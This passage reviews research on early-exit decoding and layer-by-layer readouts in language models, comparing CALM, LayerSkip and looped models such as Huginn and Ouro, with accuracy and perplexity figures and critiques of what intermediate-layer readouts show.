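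Schuster, Fisch and colleagues presented CALM, the best-known early system, in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022). They used T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder's eight layers shared one head, and each layer had a weight proportional to its number, so the first received 3% of the total and the last 22%.

CALM computes a confidence score after each layer and stops once the score passes a threshold. The score that saved the most layers was the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. The threshold can start high and fall as the text gets longer, because an early mistake affects more tokens than a late one.

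To see how much computation they could save in principle, Schuster and colleagues stopped computing each token at the first layer whose top prediction matched the final layer's. No real system can do this, since it requires knowing the final prediction in advance. On news summaries, the decoder needed an average of 1.5 of its eight layers, with almost no loss in quality. The confidence rule needed between 1.7 and 5.7 layers, depending on how much change in the output they allowed.

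This makes the lag look tiny, but the encoder had already run all its layers on the article before the decoder's first layer began. In a GPT-style model, an early layer can use only equally early states of the prompt. Schuster and colleagues report that their loss "mostly" preserved the full model's performance, but they don't compare that model layer by layer with an ordinarily trained one.

### LayerSkip, before and after

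In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison, on Meta's Llama models. They continued training Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion, with early losses, one shared head and random skipping of layers. The chance of skipping a layer rose from zero at the first layer to 10% at the last. If the skips are independent, the last three layers are all skipped together less than 0.1% of the time, so the head's training on states from the middle of the model must come almost entirely from the early losses.

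The exit rule is simpler than CALM's. The model drafts several tokens, stopping at a fixed layer for each, and then uses the remaining layers to check the whole draft at once. This check corrects mistakes, so the scores below are for the layers' predictions without it. Both models have 32 layers, and the middle layer is layer 16.

| Model and test | Middle layer, before and after | Last layer, before and after | Lag, before and after |
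|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.6%, 11.8% | 58.5%, 56.8% | 57.9, 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.0%, 14.8% | 65.5%, 62.5% | 65.5, 47.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU (four options) | 38.9%, 40.2% | 46.0%, 43.1% | 7.1, 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 27.6%, 38.1% | 66.5%, 60.5% | 38.9, 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag (four options) | 28.0%, 44.8% | 60.0%, 59.2% | 32.0, 14.4 |

About three quarters of the lag on open questions remains after the training, and roughly half on the multiple-choice tests. For Llama 2 on MMLU, the lag fell by 4.2 points, but 2.9 of those came from the last layer getting worse. The "before" models also weren't trained on the extra data, so the early losses may not account for the whole change in final accuracy.

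On ordinary text, the training removed far more of the lag. Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia at the middle layer fell from 110,000, about as bad as picking tokens at random, to 12.2, compared with 5.4 at the final layer. In bits per token, the gap between the two layers shrank from 14.3 to 1.2. This small gap is an average over mostly easy tokens, whereas on open questions errors add up across the tokens of an answer. If each token is right 60% of the time, a three-token answer is right only about 22% of the time.

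The lag nearly vanished when Elhoushi and colleagues used a new recipe to fine-tune a 24-layer model on a narrow task, turning spoken-style commands into structured ones. The model scored 79.4% at layer 12 and 82.9% at the final layer. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 85.9% with all its layers but got none right when they removed layers.

They also found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was pretrained without the early losses, more training data improved the last layer's predictions but made the middle layer's readout drastically worse. It seems unlikely that the middle layers were learning less about the text. More likely, their outputs were moving away from the form the head can decode. If so, training a model longer would increase its lag for reasons unrelated to when it computes its answers.

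### Early exit in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found a similar trend across generations of models. They stopped each model once its logits were similar enough to the final ones, and chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most five points of accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, at 7.3%. Instruction tuning also delayed the point at which the logits became similar.

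Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, which is too strong. The top token can match the final answer while logits still differ across most of the vocabulary, so a rule that waits only for the right top token could skip more. Elhoushi and colleagues estimated from a single coding prompt that a perfect rule of that kind would save up to 26% of the computation for the original Llama 7B. Wei and colleagues also took their skip figures only from models that had not been trained to exit early, so the figures describe the lag without that training.

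The least invasive remedy is to train only a new head. *AdaDecode* (2025) did this at layers 8, 16 and 24 of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the rest of the model frozen, and many tokens then had confident predictions at those layers. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), the original head at block 15 of Mistral 7B agreed with the full model on 5.5% of tokens, while a trained head agreed on 30.2%. More extensive fine-tuning of three models raised agreement only to between 35% and 53%. That fine-tuning used 866,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what LayerSkip used, and more might have helped.

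So far, stopping early saves a moderate amount of computation in practice. *FlexEE* (2026) stops Llama 2 7B after an average of 22.8 or 24.9 layers, depending on how early it allows an exit.

The most systematic recent test is *Telescopic Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used a much smaller model with 20 layers and 200 million parameters. Every training step scored predictions from the full model and from one randomly chosen depth. All 20 depths became usable, but perplexity still fell steadily from 81 at the first layer to 15 at the last, a difference of 2.4 bits per token. The full model was only modestly worse than an ordinarily trained model of the same size, which reached 14.0. The layers in this design also get wider with depth, so the gap between the first and last layers reflects width as well as the number of layers.

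When Zhang and colleagues applied training losses only at layers 11, 16 and 20, the readouts at other layers were useless, with perplexities from a hundred to over a hundred thousand. A loss at one layer evidently does little to improve the readouts at neighbouring layers.

### The computation may have moved

Suppose exit training raises a middle layer's accuracy from 10% to 50%. The training changed the layers themselves by rewarding them for predicting the next token early, and they may have learned to do work that the original model did later. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the original model already had the answer to those extra 40% of questions at that layer and that the head just couldn't read it.

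There is some evidence that this happens. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the head at a depth that had not been trained with its own loss. This recovered most of the lost performance, but perplexity was still about six times as high, a difference of 2.6 bits, as at a depth where the layers were trained too. The remaining difference came from changing the layers. Some of it may reflect information that was already present in a form no linear head could read, but it is at least as plausible that the layers learned to do new computation.

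Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, provide a more extreme case. They trained small models that run the same stack of layers four times. With a loss after every run, perplexity after the first run was within 1% of perplexity after the fourth, so the lag had almost disappeared and the later runs contributed almost nothing. But the final predictions were worse than with a loss only at the end, with a perplexity of 6.04 instead of 5.40 in the smaller model and 5.35 instead of 4.88 in the larger.

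Sharma and Vu trace this to the length of the hidden state. It grew to tens of thousands in these models, and the final normalisation discards it. A vector of length 100 added at right angles to a state of length 40,000 turns it by only 0.14 degrees, so the later runs could hardly change the prediction. Penalising the length made the later runs useful again and removed most of the drawback. A vanishing lag can therefore mean that the later layers no longer have much effect on the prediction.

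The objection is much weaker against the lag that remains after exit training. If a layer still can't give the answer after being trained to do so, the original layer, which had no such training, probably hadn't computed it either. This inference could be wrong, because the weight on the early loss may have been small or the training short, and an early layer has to produce output that later layers can use as well as the head. Still, the 48 points that Llama 3 lost on TriviaQA by stopping halfway after exit training are better evidence of missing computation than the 66 points it lost before that training.

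A tuned lens on the original model is a useful comparison for the part of the lag that training removes, because the lens leaves the layers unchanged. If the lens raises accuracy from 10% to 30% and exit training raises it to 50%, the last 20 points most likely come from computation that moved to earlier layers. This can understate how much computation moved, because the lens may supply some answers itself, as in the example of France and Paris.

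### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, reuse one block of layers several times for each token. They might seem ideal for studying the lag because every pass through the block ends at the same place in the network, so one would expect the states there to share a format and the readouts to improve steadily.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, four recurrent layers and two closing layers. They gave it arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and ran the recurrent layers 16 times, for 68 layers in all. They decoded every state with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the two closing layers.

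The rank of the model's eventual answer rose and fell in every pass. With the logit lens, it was good after the first three recurrent layers and very poor after the fourth, while with the coda lens it was good only after the fourth. From the same state after the fourth layer, the logit lens produced tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", and the coda lens produced digits. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks different because it has to work as input to both the next pass and the closing layers.

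The model can't have lost and regained its answer 16 times, since the answer is still readable with the coda lens exactly where the logit lens misses it. An accuracy curve over all 68 layers would therefore zigzag because of the readout alone. Lu and colleagues concluded that one has to check a lens layer by layer, and they compared only states from the same place in each pass. Even then, they found little sign that the model computed the bracketed part before the final result. Without written reasoning, more passes also barely helped on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off.

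A follow-up, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), compares Huginn with Ouro-2.6B, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times and was trained with a loss at the end of every loop. At the end of a loop, the logit lens gave the model's eventual output token 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop.

So a prediction readable at layer 48 becomes unreadable in the next loop and readable again at layer 96. The poor readout in between is not evidence that the model lacks an answer, because it had already produced one at layer 48. Wang and Reid found that each loop turns its results into something close to output tokens, which the next loop re-encodes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which also take readouts from looped models, both caution that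 a readout shows what the head can decode, not what later computation uses.

For a state to decode well on its own, the loss has to apply to that state directly. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) examined models trained on a weighted mixture of the states from all passes. Decoding only the last state made their predictions about 0.2 bits per byte worse, even with no early exit. A model trained with a loss on each pass did not have this problem.

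The output head is reliable at the end of each of Ouro's loops, so an answer that appears late there is more likely to mean that the model hadn't finished computing it earlier. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top prediction after one loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't settle until the fourth. These are only two prompts, but they fit the idea that harder questions need more computation.

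Huginn's states were weakly readable throughout the recurrent layers, where the logit lens matched the next token 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 63% at the end. Wang and Reid think this is because training used a random number of passes, so the head had to decode states from many depths. That would explain readable states at the end of a pass better than readable states in the middle of one, because training never stopped mid-pass. Wang and Reid also found the highest probabilities after the fourth recurrent layer, where Lu and colleagues found the worst ranks. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different prompts and a few very bad ranks can dominate an average.

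### More depth and better readouts

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) avoided the zigzag by reading predictions from eight models only at the end of each pass, through each model's own output path. They measured how well each pass predicted the next token in prompts such as mathematics problems.

| Model | Passes run | What happened to accuracy |
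|---|---|---|
| Ouro, base versions | 6 | Best at pass 3 or 4, then fell (in the 1.4B model, from 60.5% to 58.0%) |
| Ouro, reasoning versions | 6 | Best at pass 1 or 2 on most datasets |
| Huginn | 16 | Rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all the gain by pass 10 |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 8 and 16 | Rose by 2 to 4 points, then stayed flat |
| LoopUS | 20 | Rose from 24.0% to 42.1% after one further pass, then stayed flat |

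Only Huginn comes close to improving steadily with more passes, and even its gains level off. Ouro was trained with four passes, and its base versions get worse when they run for more than four. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo were trained with a random number of passes and receive the prompt again at each pass, and either of these could keep them stable.

The decline in the reasoning versions of Ouro is harder to interpret. In the 1.4B model, the later passes corrected 7.0% of first predictions and changed 9.1% from right to wrong. But fine-tuning for reasoning may have made these models better at solving problems at the expense of predicting the text of a problem, which is a different skill.

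For 76% to 89% of the tokens that Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo generated, the top prediction was the same from the first pass to the last. A single pass can be long, however. In Ouro-2.6B it runs through 48 layers, more than Llama 3 8B has in total. The top prediction changed between passes about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. This result is an average over all tokens, most of which need no calculation, so it does not necessarily contradict Wang and Reid's examples.
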